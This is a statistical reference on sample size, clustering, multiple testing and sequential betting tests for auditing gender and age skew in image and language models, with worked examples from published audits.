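How precise is GPT's average of 70.6% men? If the claim concerns only these four prompts, the only uncertainty is which images the generator happened to return. Each prompt's share has a variance of p(1 − p)/400. Adding up the four variances and dividing by 4² gives the variance of the average, and its square root is 0.9 percentage points. The margin is therefore ±1.8 points. (Treating all 1,600 images as one simple sample gives ±2.2 points. That is slightly too wide, because the auditor fixed the number of images per prompt and left nothing about the mix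 to chance.)

If the four prompts are meant to represent all neutral ways of asking for a person, the choice of prompts is a second source of random error. The audit then has only four observations, one share for each prompt. Their standard deviation is 32.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 32.6/√4, or 16.3 points. A standard deviation estimated from so few observations is very uncertain, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 under Student's t distribution. The margin is therefore ±52 points, and the interval runs from 19% to beyond 100%, so the audit does not establish even that neutral wordings in general produce a male majority.

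Statisticians call the prompts "fixed" in the first calculation and "random" in the second. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies only to the prompts tested, while the second applies to the wider set of prompts they represent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether the second kind is needed depends on how the sample was drawn, not just on whether outputs within a group are correlated. An auditor who has listed every prompt of interest can treat the prompts as fixed. Someone who writes "GPT Image 1.5 depicts people as men" on the basis of four prompts is treating them as a sample, whether or not they calculate the interval that way.

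The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the outputs were independent. Here it is 16.3²/1.14², or about 200, so the 1,600 images are worth about eight independent ones for a claim about neutral wordings in general. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula shows where such a large number comes from:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two images from the same prompt. In this audit ρ is roughly 0.5, and n − 1 is 399. Even a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 5 with 400 images per prompt.

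Gemini's female majority remains clear when the prompts are treated as a random sample. Its average share of women is 93.7%, with a margin of about ±10 points. The difference between the generators also remains clear. Gemini's share of women is higher for all four prompts, by an average of 64 points, with a margin of ±43 points.

The evidence for an age difference is weaker than Balestri's t statistic of 42 suggests. The people in GPT Image 1.5's images appear 5.2 years older on average, which is 42 times the standard error if all the images are independent. But the gap is 9.6 years for the prompt "a human being" and only 0.5 years for "someone". Using the four prompts' gaps as the data gives a t statistic of 2.5, which is not significant at the 5% level with only four prompts.

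The intervals for random prompts assume that the four prompts behave like a random sample of neutral wordings. Balestri chose them because people consider them interchangeable, and nobody has a list of all neutral wordings to sample from. The average also gives each wording equal weight, although users may type some much more often than others. If 70% of users typed "someone" and 10% typed each of the other three, 45% of the people they saw would be men, compared with 67% if "a person" were the wording typed by 70%.

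### Near-synonyms in an older generator

Teo and colleagues found similar sensitivity to wording in 2023, when they tested Stable Diffusion with four prompts that began "A photo with the face of". In the hand-labelled images, which needed no classifier correction, women made up 18.6% of the results for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". An auditor who used only the last prompt would have found the generator roughly balanced.

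Some of these differences recur across models. In Stable Diffusion, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini, "a person" produced a higher share of women than "a human being" or "an individual". This suggests that models from different developers share some associations with these words, though three models are too few to prove a general rule.

The scene described in a prompt can also affect the measured skew. Many audits use bare templates of the form "A photo of" followed by the subject. Dai and colleagues compared these with detailed scenes by using Stable Diffusion 3 to render 246 subjects in an original scene, a second scene and a template. They measured how strongly each subject's images leaned towards a stereotype. The average squared difference between the original scene and the template was 0.198, compared with 0.095 when they shuffled the labels matching images to prompts, so chance would explain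 only about half of the difference. An audit of "a photo of a nurse" may therefore poorly predict how a model depicts nurses in a busy ward.

### Dividing a budget of 2,000 images

For m random prompts with n images each, the variance of the average share has two parts:

variance = B/m + W/(m × n)

B, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the true shares differ between prompts. W, the within-prompt variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. Adding prompts reduces both terms, but adding images per prompt reduces only the second. For GPT Image 1.5, Balestri's figures give B = 0.106 and W = 0.128. With four prompts, the first term is 0.0265 and the second is 0.00008, so even an unlimited number of images per prompt would leave the standard error at 16.3 points.

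The table shows different ways to divide 2,000 images. One column uses the values for GPT Image 1.5, and the other is for a hypothetical steadier generator whose shares have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50%.

| Prompts × images per prompt | Margin, GPT Image 1.5 | Margin, steadier generator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 500 | ±52 points | ±8.7 points |
| 10 × 200 | ±23 | ±4.4 |
| 20 × 100 | ±15 | ±3.3 |
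| 100 × 20 | ±6.6 | ±2.4 |
| 500 × 4 | ±3.3 | ±2.2 |
| 2,000 × 1 | ±2.1 | ±2.2 |

For a claim about neutral wordings in general, more prompts are never worse in this table, but how much they help depends on the generator. The two terms of the formula are equal when n = W/B, which is about one image per prompt for GPT Image 1.5 and about 100 for the steadier generator. Beyond that number, more images of the same prompt help little. An auditor won't know B in advance but can estimate it from a trial run of perhaps 30 prompts with ten images each. Four prompts are too few, since Balestri's four shares are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 18 points up to the largest possible.

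One image per prompt is rarely the best design in practice, because it gives no information about individual prompts and can't separate B from W. Good prompts also take time to write and check. If adding a prompt costs as much as generating c images, the cheapest design for a given precision has

n = √( c × W/B )

images per prompt. With c = 100, that is 11 images for GPT Image 1.5 and about 100 for the steadier generator.

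Generating more images per prompt is the better choice when the auditor cares about particular prompts. Estimating the share of women among generated surgeons to within 5 points takes 385 images for the surgeon prompt, and images of pilots don't help. With 20 images per prompt, each prompt's share has a margin of error of up to ±22 points, even though the average over 100 prompts is fairly precise.

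Two experiments on image quality and variety give a rough idea of how many prompts are needed to compare generators. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had people rate images that four generators made from 1,000 captions. They then recalculated the scores using smaller sets of captions, drawing 500 sets of each size. The intervals for different generators overlapped widely in small sets, and consistent conclusions required more than 100 prompts. Elsewhere, the paper says a stable ranking requires more than 500 samples. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that its comparisons gave the same results when the set was reduced to 74 concepts. Much smaller sets no longer showed significant differences between similar models such as Imagen 2.5 and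 Imagen 3. Neither experiment measured demographic shares, so these numbers are only a starting point.

An auditor who needs hundreds of prompts may ask a language model to write them, but the result won't be a random sample of wordings. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked each of six language models for 1,000 image prompts describing a person in a coat, with specified proportions for gender and race. The models systematically missed those proportions. A safer method is to collect a long list of wordings, ideally from real users, and choose from it with a random number generator.

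### How well a few seeds rank the prompts

Some audits generate only a few images per prompt and then identify the most skewed prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai and colleagues' benchmark, shows how reliable such rankings are. For each scene, the researchers generated a neutral image, one with a stereotypical attribute and one with the opposite attribute. A vision-language model scored how stereotypical each image was, from 0 to 5. The neutral image's lean is positive if its score is closer to that of the stereotypical image. Across scenes, the leans from two seeds had a correlation of 0.62, and Dai and colleagues report a reliability of 0.83 for the average of three seeds.

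The second figure follows from the first. Suppose each lean is the sum of the scene's true lean and an independent error from the seed, and set the total variance to 1. Two seeds for the same scene share only the true lean, so their correlation is the true lean's part of the variance. That part is 0.62, and the error accounts for the other 0.38. Averaging three seeds leaves the true part unchanged and divides the error variance by three:

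0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38/3) = 0.83

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. The result is the expected correlation between two separate averages of three seeds each. Under the same assumptions, a reliability of 0.9 takes six seeds and 0.95 takes 12.

High reliability means that the scenes differ by much more than the error, but the estimated skew for any one scene can still be imprecise. If every prompt had the same true share of women, the reliability would be zero with three seeds or 3,000, because there would be no true differences to rank.

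Even with a reliability of 0.83, a prompt can also look skewed because of the particular seeds used. Dai and colleagues selected 1,831 of 4,705 scenes because at least one of two judges found that their neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. When they rendered 300 of the selected scenes with three new seeds, the average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20, and the proportion of scenes that leaned towards the stereotype fell from 86.6% to 61.2%. Among the rejected scenes, 8.7% leaned that way on the new seeds, compared with none before. An auditor who publishes a list of the ten most skewed prompts should therefore generate new images for those ten and report the new shares.

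### Outputs from one conversation or one request

Asking a chatbot to "invent 20 doctors" can give different results from asking it 20 times, in new sessions, to invent a doctor, because within one response the doctors already described become part of the model's input. In an extreme case, a model might always begin with a man and then alternate between women and men. Every list of 20 would then contain exactly ten women, while separate requests would never produce any. Because the count would be the same in every list, an auditor might conclude that the estimate had no error.

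Experiments with random numbers show milder versions of this. Zhao and colleagues asked 11 language models to draw from 15 specified probability distributions, either 1,000 times in one response or in 1,000 separate requests. In one response, the median model matched 7% of the distributions. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models matched none. Separate requests are still suitable for an audit because they accurately show the model's own tendencies, whereas in a long response later draws can compensate for earlier ones. Those tendencies differ from the distribution specified in the prompt.

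*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found that when a model drew several values in one response, each value was strongly correlated with those just before it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), some lists repeated the same values every ten items, and the first values in each list did not follow the requested distribution. An auditor who wants to know what users get from a single request should start a new session for every output. If users typically ask for lists, the auditor should generate many lists and treat each one as a cluster, meaning a group of related outputs.

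Images from the same request can also be correlated because they share a rewritten prompt. In the earlier example, the prompt rewriter inserts "female" into 40% of requests for a doctor, and the image model otherwise draws women 10% of the time. If the software rewrites the prompt once for each grid of four images, the correlation within a grid is 0.78, and Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1 + 0.78 × 3, or about 3.3. A sample of 400 images in 100 grids would then have a margin of error of about ±9 points, compared with ±5 points for 400 images from separate requests.

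Timing can create clusters too. If an auditor runs all the requests for one prompt on Monday and all those for another on Tuesday, an unannounced update on Monday night will look like an effect of wording. Sending the requests in random order prevents this.

### Reusing seeds

With an open image model, an auditor can use the same seed for two prompts or two settings, so that both pictures start from the same noise. Teo and colleagues show such pairs from Stable Diffusion. In some, changing the prompt changes the person's apparent gender but not the pose or other general features.

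Sharing seeds makes comparisons more precise, because the variance of a difference falls when the two results are positively correlated. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% women takes 1,565 images per setting with fresh seeds. If two images from the same seed had a correlation of 0.6, about 625 seeds would be enough. Researchers who compare generation methods often share seeds for this reason. *Images Talk Back* (2026), for instance, uses the same starting noise for every method for each of 553 prompts and six seeds. Most commercial image models don't let users control the seed, according to *AtelierEval* (2026).

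Reusing seeds across prompts makes an estimated average less precise. An auditor who runs the same ten seeds on 100 prompts gets 1,000 images but only ten different starting points. If the seed accounts for a tenth of the variance at a share of 50%, it contributes √(0.025/10), or 5 percentage points, to the standard error. The formula for 1,000 independent images gives a standard error of only 1.6 points. Using new seeds for every prompt avoids the problem.

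Reusing images gives no new information about the generator. To test their classifier correction on Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues labelled a pool of about 2,000 images, about 500 for each of four prompts, and drew 30 batches of 400 images per prompt from it. For "an individual", the batches gave an uncorrected interval of ±0.5 points. That is a reasonable way to check a method against the pool's known share, but an estimate of the generator's share has a margin of ±3.4 points because it is based on only about 500 distinct images.

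### Calculating with clusters

The cluster bootstrap accounts for clustering without a separate formula for every design. It resamples whole prompts and keeps all the images of each prompt it draws. An ordinary bootstrap resamples single images as if they were independent, which makes the confidence interval much too narrow.

Dai and colleagues used this method for their 1,831 scenes with three seeds each. According to one judge, 71.6% of the 5,493 neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, with an interval from 70.0% to 73.0%. The design effect is only about 1.6, compared with 200 in Balestri's audit, because each prompt contributes three images instead of 400. All the scenes used the same three seeds, so the interval, which comes from resampling scenes, doesn't capture differences between seeds. The proportion was 67.7% with one seed and over 73% with each of the others. The cause of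 this difference is unclear, since two other ways of scoring the same images showed no similar drop.

Clustered standard errors serve the same purpose but use a formula. For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the overall average from each image's score and adds up the differences. To get the standard error, the auditor squares these totals, adds them together, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of images. Miller describes the method as a sliding scale from counting a cluster as one observation, when all its outputs are identical, to giving the ordinary standard error, when they are uncorrelated. The *evalci* library includes this method.

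Both methods need many clusters. For the four GPT prompts, the clustered standard error is 14.1 points, and multiplying it by the usual 1.96 gives a margin of ±28 points, about half the margin from Student's t. The cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 44% to 96%, which is also much too narrow. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters and a nominal false alarm rate of 5% give false alarms 8–12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, likewise found in simulations that clustered intervals contain the true value too rarely when there is little data.

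Their alternative is a Bayesian multilevel model. It treats each prompt's share as a draw from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d, and each prompt's count as a binomial draw with that share as the probability. A large d means the prompts have similar shares. The software estimates θ, d and every prompt's share together, and uncertainty about d widens the interval for θ.

The model also improves estimates for prompts with few images by moving them towards the average. If θ and d were known, the estimate for a prompt with x men in n images would be

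(x + dθ) / (n + d)

Suppose the overall average is 70% men, and a new prompt returns two men in ten images. If d is 1, prompts vary about as widely as in GPT Image 1.5, and the estimate for the new prompt is 25% men, close to the observed 20%. If d is 20, the shares typically differ by only 10 points, and the estimate is 53%, because a chance result is then more plausible than such an unusual prompt.

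Four prompts provide little information about d, so the width of the interval for θ depends largely on the auditor's prior for d. The auditor should show the result under at least two priors, or report the four shares separately and make no claim about other wordings.

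## Running many tests and stopping early

A 5% false alarm rate applies when the auditor runs one test and fixes the number of outputs in advance. Many audits instead test dozens of prompts and highlight the worst, or stop as soon as the results look clear. Both habits produce more false alarms and exaggerate skews, even when the outputs are independent and every label is correct.

### Eighty tests at once

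*Newer Is Not Fairer* tests 20 occupations on four models, which makes 80 tests. If none of the models had any skew, tests at the 5% level would still produce four false alarms on average (80 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, so with 80 tests a P value has to be below 0.0625%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the method misses many real skews. With 100 images, an auditor needs 68 of one gender instead of 61 to report a skew, and the power to detect a ten-point skew falls from 46% to 6%. Reaching 80% power takes about 450 images per combination instead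 of 194.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a version of Bonferroni's method that misses fewer real effects. With m tests, the auditor compares the smallest P value with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The cut-off can rise because each skew already established leaves one fewer test that could be a false alarm. In an example with ten tests, the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 44% to 57%. The guarantee against false alarms is the same as Bonferroni's, so Holm argues that his method should replace Bonferroni's wherever it is used for testing. However, Holm's method doesn't give narrower confidence intervals.

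Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a looser standard that limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported results. With m tests, the auditor finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest P value is at most i × 5%/m, then reports that result and all those with smaller P values.

The table shows the results of applying the three methods to an invented audit of eight occupations, with 100 images per occupation. The P values come from the exact binomial test against equal shares.

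| Occupation | Women | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 34 | 0.18% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Nurse | 64 | 0.66% | 0.63% | 0.71% | 1.25% |
| Judge | 37 | 1.20% | 0.63% | 0.83% | 1.88% |
| Teacher | 62 | 2.10% | 0.63% | 1.00% | 2.50% |
| Chef | 39 | 3.52% | 0.63% | 1.25% | 3.13% |
| Lawyer | 43 | 19.3% | 0.63% | 1.67% | 3.75% |
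| Writer | 54 | 48.4% | 0.63% | 2.50% | 4.38% |
| Artist | 49 | 92.0% | 0.63% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five skews. With Bonferroni, they would report only the one for the pilot. Holm's method would add the nurse but stop at the judge. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they would report the first four.

With Bonferroni or Holm, the list of reported skews will include a false alarm in at most 5% of audits. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the average share of false alarms on such lists to 5%. This average gives no guarantee about a particular occupation, so an auditor who plans to single out the teacher result should use Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which of several hundred prompts to study further. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, and using fresh seeds for every prompt makes the tests independent.

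The choice of correction can affect a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of two heart attack treatments that had made 15 comparisons without any correction. Three differences, in allergic reactions and bleeding, were significant under the Bonferroni correction. Under their new method, lower mortality was also significant, with a P value of 0.0095.

Benjamini–Hochberg is only slightly stricter than no correction when most of the skews are large. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 64 of the 80 combinations were more than 9.8 points from an even split, and the cut-off for the 64th smallest P value is 4%, compared with 5% uncorrected. Even without correction, 80 tests at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms if there were no skews, too few to explain the 64 found.

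### The most skewed prompt on the list

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images for each of 20 prompts, and every image has a 60% chance of showing a man. The prompt with the most men will show about 69% men on average, or about 87% if the auditor generates only ten images per prompt. Both figures exceed 60% because picking the highest count favors prompts whose counts chance has pushed up.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates are close together. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the largest bias with small samples, noisy data and near-ties. When one candidate was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because a correction adds its own random error. If the most skewed prompt produces 98% men and the next most skewed produces 75%, there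 is little bias to correct.

The safest remedy, as with the rankings in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, is to estimate the selected prompt's share from new images alone. This adds little work, because only the prompts that the auditor plans to highlight need new images. When new images are unavailable, as in a reanalysis of a published audit, statistical methods can correct the interval for the selection. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers one that also applies to the top-ranked models on leaderboards.

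The other remedy, shrinkage, moves every estimate towards the average, as the multilevel model does. In the 1970s, Efron and Morris used it to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the season from their first 45 turns at bat. The shrunken predictions had less than half the mean squared error of the players' raw averages.

The auditor can decide how far to shrink each estimate toward the average by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected from chance alone. Suppose 20 prompts average 60% men, and their shares have a standard deviation of 7 points (a variance of 49). With 100 images per prompt, chance contributes a variance of about 24, so true differences account for the other 25, about 51% of the total. A prompt with 75% men is 15 points above the average, and keeping 51% of that distance gives an estimate of about 68%. If the standard deviation were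 25 points, the auditor would keep 96% of the distance.

Shrinkage reduces the average error over all prompts but can make individual estimates worse. If a list has 19 engineering jobs and one nursing job, shrinkage pulls the estimate for the nursing job towards those for the engineering jobs, although there is no reason to expect them to be similar. Estimating from fresh images avoids this problem.

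### Looking at the results too often

An auditor who tests after every batch of images and stops at the first significant result gives chance several opportunities to produce a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical calculations in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for 5% tests at equal intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
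|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

An auditor who keeps testing as the sample grows, with no limit on the number of tests, is certain to get a false alarm. Even an auditor who tests only twice, doubling the sample after a P value of 7%, has a false alarm rate of 8%.

The false-alarm rate is lower for counts of men and women. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the original binomial calculation with a 5% test after every draw. By 100 draws, about 23% of the simulations had given a false alarm. This is less than 37% because a test can't reach significance with fewer than six outputs, and because whole-number counts keep each test's false-alarm rate below 5%.

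Pocock found that early looks at the data were common in medicine. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed their results before the end, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter P value cut-off at each one. The cut-off is 1.58% for five looks, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for 20. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial, the fifth look gave a P value between 1.58% and 5%, which made the result "interesting but inconclusive".

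This design suits an audit with a known budget. If a generator produces 60% men, a single test needs 194 outputs to detect the skew with 80% power. Checking the results up to five times, and stopping once the skew is detected, takes about 155 outputs on average and at most about 240. If the generator is balanced, the audit almost always uses all 240.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that lets the auditor look after every output and stop at any time. They imagine a sceptic who bets that a system is unfair. If the bets are fair under the hypothesis of no bias, a large profit is evidence against it. Their test compares a model's decisions about two groups of people, but the same idea works for one generator and equal shares:

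1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 unit.
2. Before each output, the auditor chooses a bet, using only the earlier outputs.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if the output shows a man and by 0.8 if it shows a woman.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the auditor stops and reports a skew.

With a balanced generator, each bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 on average, so the expected wealth stays at 1, and no stopping rule can raise it. If the wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of audits, those audits alone would bring the average above 1. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. This result is called Ville's inequality. A threshold of 100 would limit the false alarm rate to 1%.

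After 50 men and 50 women, the wealth is 1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰, or 0.13. After 62 men and 38 women, it is 16.9, which is still too low to stop, although an ordinary test planned for 100 outputs would report a skew. The wealth is also how many times more probable the outputs are if the model's share of men is 60% than if it is 50%.

If the true share is 60%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

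0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.0201

per output. The target is ln(20), or 3.0, so the test takes about 150 outputs on average. Individual audits vary widely. Half finish within about 120 outputs, and one in ten takes more than 300.

This bet only looks for a male majority, so its average of 150 outputs should be compared with a fixed test in one direction, which needs about 153 outputs for 80% power, rather than with the standard fixed test, which needs 194. After 153 outputs, the betting test has found the skew in only about 64% of audits. To reach 80%, the auditor must be willing to draw up to about 220 outputs, although early stops bring the average down to about 130. To look for a skew in either direction, the auditor puts half a unit on each gender. The winning half then has to grow 40-fold, which takes about 190 outputs on average.

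An auditor who knows what size of skew to expect and will keep to a plan gains little from a betting test. The test is more useful when the number of outputs is uncertain or when someone may want to extend the audit later.

### Choosing the bet

A badly chosen bet never causes extra false alarms, but it can miss a real skew. The table gives the approximate average number of outputs needed for the wealth to reach 20.

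| Multiplier for a man / a woman | 55% men | 60% men | 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / 0.9 | 600 | 200 | 85 |
| 1.2 / 0.8 | No steady growth | 150 | 50 |
| 1.4 / 0.6 | No steady growth | No steady growth | 40 |

The best multipliers are twice the true share of each gender. Betting too much is worse than betting too little, because a large loss takes several wins to recover. With a true share of 60%, halving the stake from 0.2 to 0.1 means the test needs 50 more outputs, while doubling it to 0.4 stops the auditor's money from growing. Betting on the wrong gender is even worse. If the generator draws 60% women, an auditor who bets on men, with multipliers of 1.2 for each man and 0.8 for each woman, typically has 0.002 units left after 100 outputs.

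Auditors don't know the true share of men, so they can base each bet on the earlier outputs. After t outputs with m men, they can estimate the share as (m + 1)/(t + 2). If the next output shows a man, the wealth is multiplied by twice this estimate. If it shows a woman, the wealth is multiplied by twice the estimated share of women. The first bet is zero, and later bets favour whichever gender has appeared more often. If exactly 60% of the outputs show men throughout, the wealth passes 20 after about 280 outputs. With 80% men it takes only about 25, so an auditor who had planned for a small skew could stop with most of the planned outputs unused.

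Chugg and colleagues use a more elaborate betting rule for the same purpose. They compared it with ordinary tests repeated after every batch, using credit, census and insurance data. The uncorrected tests sometimes stopped sooner, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. When they made the tests stricter with each batch to control false alarms, the tests were slower than the betting rule.

If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches the threshold, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and report a skew if the wealth is at least 20 × U. With a wealth of 10, that happens half the time. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, but a developer could reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a random number, and the auditor can't collect more outputs afterwards.

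The bets can also include a tolerance, so small differences don't count as unfair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests against a tolerance, and aims to judge a classifier from as few queries as possible.

### Intervals that allow any stopping time

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each output. In at least 95% of audits, every interval in the series contains the true share. The guarantee for an ordinary 95% interval covers only one sample size.

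To build a confidence interval that allows early stopping, the auditor plays a separate betting game against every possible share of men p, starting each with a wealth of 1. If the current estimate of the share is e, the auditor multiplies the game's wealth by e/p for a man and (1 − e)/(1 − p) for a woman, which is fair if p is correct. The interval contains every p whose game's wealth is below 20. Because the game against the true share is fair, it reaches 20, and so excludes the true share, in at most 5% of audits.

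With the estimate (m + 1)/(t + 2), the calculation becomes short. The interval contains every p for which

C(t, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(t − m) > 1 / (20(t + 1))

For 60 men in 100 outputs, this gives 44% to 75%, compared with 50% to 69% for the Wilson interval. For 600 in 1,000, it gives 54% to 65%, compared with 57% to 63%. An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance should use the narrower Wilson interval.

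Confidence sequences also help when stopping early inflates the observed share. If an audit using the 1.2/0.8 bet stops after exactly 50 outputs, 35 of them (70%) are always men, even if the true share is 60%. Audits stop early when the outputs happen to include many men, so their observed shares are too high, as is the observed share for the most skewed prompt on a list. The auditor should report the confidence sequence at the stopping point or estimate the share from a new sample of fixed size.

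### Watching a hosted model for changes

An audit describes a hosted model only until the provider changes it, and providers often don't announce changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted language models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It compared the probabilities that each model assigned to a single word or word fragment, and found 37 suspected changes in 29 models. When the researchers asked two providers about the suspected changes, neither would give details, and one said it makes changes regularly.

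Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to give two different answers, since a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each one. It then monitors only the answers. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only answers, and the researchers applied it to 131 hosted models.

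The same reasoning suggests monitoring demographic shares with prompts that start near 50%, where a given change in odds takes fewer images to detect. If an update multiplies the odds of drawing a man by 1.5, a prompt that produced 50% men will produce 60%, and detecting the change takes about 390 images from each version. A prompt that produced 95% men will produce 96.6%, and detecting that change takes about 2,400 images from each version.

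These monitors detect any kind of change, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the demographic audit and check whether the skew has changed. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests for a change in one chosen behaviour. The test sends each prompt to the old and new models and scores both answers between 0 and 1. A small neural network trained on the earlier scores sets the next bet, and the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20.

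They removed the safety training from three language models step by step, saving ten altered versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the answers. For one of the models, Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. With only 24 runs per model, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 20%, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment is.

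The test also has a tolerance, so it can ignore small differences. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference that changing the sampling settings made to Llama 3's toxicity scores. With 4,000 samples, the test still detected all five versions of the model that had been further trained on unrelated tasks. In another experiment, they compared Llama 3's translations with those of a much better translation model, and the test detected the difference after 100 samples in nearly all of 32 runs.

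None of these experiments measured demographics, but an auditor could score each output 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The comparison requires outputs from the old version, so the auditor should save plenty before the provider withdraws it.

A long balanced period can delay the detection of a later skew. Suppose a generator is balanced for 400 outputs and then an update raises the share of men to 60%. With the 1.2/0.8 bet, the wealth has typically fallen to 0.0003 by the time of the update, and reaching 20 takes about 550 more outputs, compared with 150 when starting from 1 unit. Bets based on earlier outputs lose less because they stay small while the counts are even. The auditor could also restart the test with 1 unit every month, but 12 separate 5% tests give at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the yearly rate below 5%, and detecting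 a share of 60% then takes about 275 outputs on average.

### Monitoring many prompts at once

Monitoring 20 occupations means running 20 games in parallel. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining them into a single test of whether any occupation is skewed. The Bonferroni version raises an alarm when the wealth in any one game reaches 20 × 20, or 400. The others raise it when the average or the product of all the wealths reaches 20.

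The product works better than the average when many occupations have a skew, but worse when only a few do. If all 20 games have a wealth of 1.5, the average is 1.5 and the product is about 3,300. If one game has reached 400 and the other 19 have fallen to 0.5, the average is 20.5 and the product is below 0.001. Bharti and colleagues therefore propose a balanced test, which puts half the starting unit on the average and half on the product.

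In 1,000 simulations of 250 data streams, with a 1% false alarm rate, the Bonferroni, average and balanced tests were the fastest when only a few streams deviated from zero. The product test still hadn't raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. When 30% of the streams deviated, all four tests took similar times. When 75% deviated, the product and balanced tests raised an alarm within about 50 steps, ahead of the other two.

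The pattern was the same for a medical image model tested on ten kinds of image. Its predictions were noticeably biased for eight of them, and the product and balanced tests detected the bias first. After the researchers corrected the bias for every kind except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were the fastest, and the balanced test was almost as fast.

The product is valid only if the streams are independent, so an auditor who uses it should draw fresh seeds for every prompt. An alarm from the combined test means that at least one occupation has a skew, but it doesn't identify which. To name a skewed occupation while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor can wait until that occupation's own wealth reaches 400.

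## Judging a published audit by its sample

Readers can apply most of the checks in this reference to someone else's published audit without having the images. They need the claim they want to rely on, the numbers in the methods section and a calculator.

1. Count the outputs behind the figure in question, not the total. For a share near 50%, 0.98 divided by the square root of that number is the 95% margin, and 1.4 divided by it is the smallest skew that a test has an 80% chance of detecting.
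2. Count the prompts and seeds, and check whether the claim goes beyond those prompts.
3. Find out how often the labeller is wrong about each group, and how many outputs the auditors checked.
4. Look for outputs that the auditors discarded or couldn't label, and for requests that the generator refused.
5. Note the model version, the settings and the date.
6. Count all the comparisons the auditors made, including those they don't highlight.

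It also helps to redo some of the arithmetic, because percentages have to fit the number of outputs.

### 8,000 images, 100 at a time

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, the September 2026 audit by Gupta and Brown, contains 8,000 images, but only 100 for each occupation in each version of Stable Diffusion. With 100 images, the smallest detectable skew is 14 points. That sample is more than enough to detect the skew among programmers, at least 97% of whom were men in every version.

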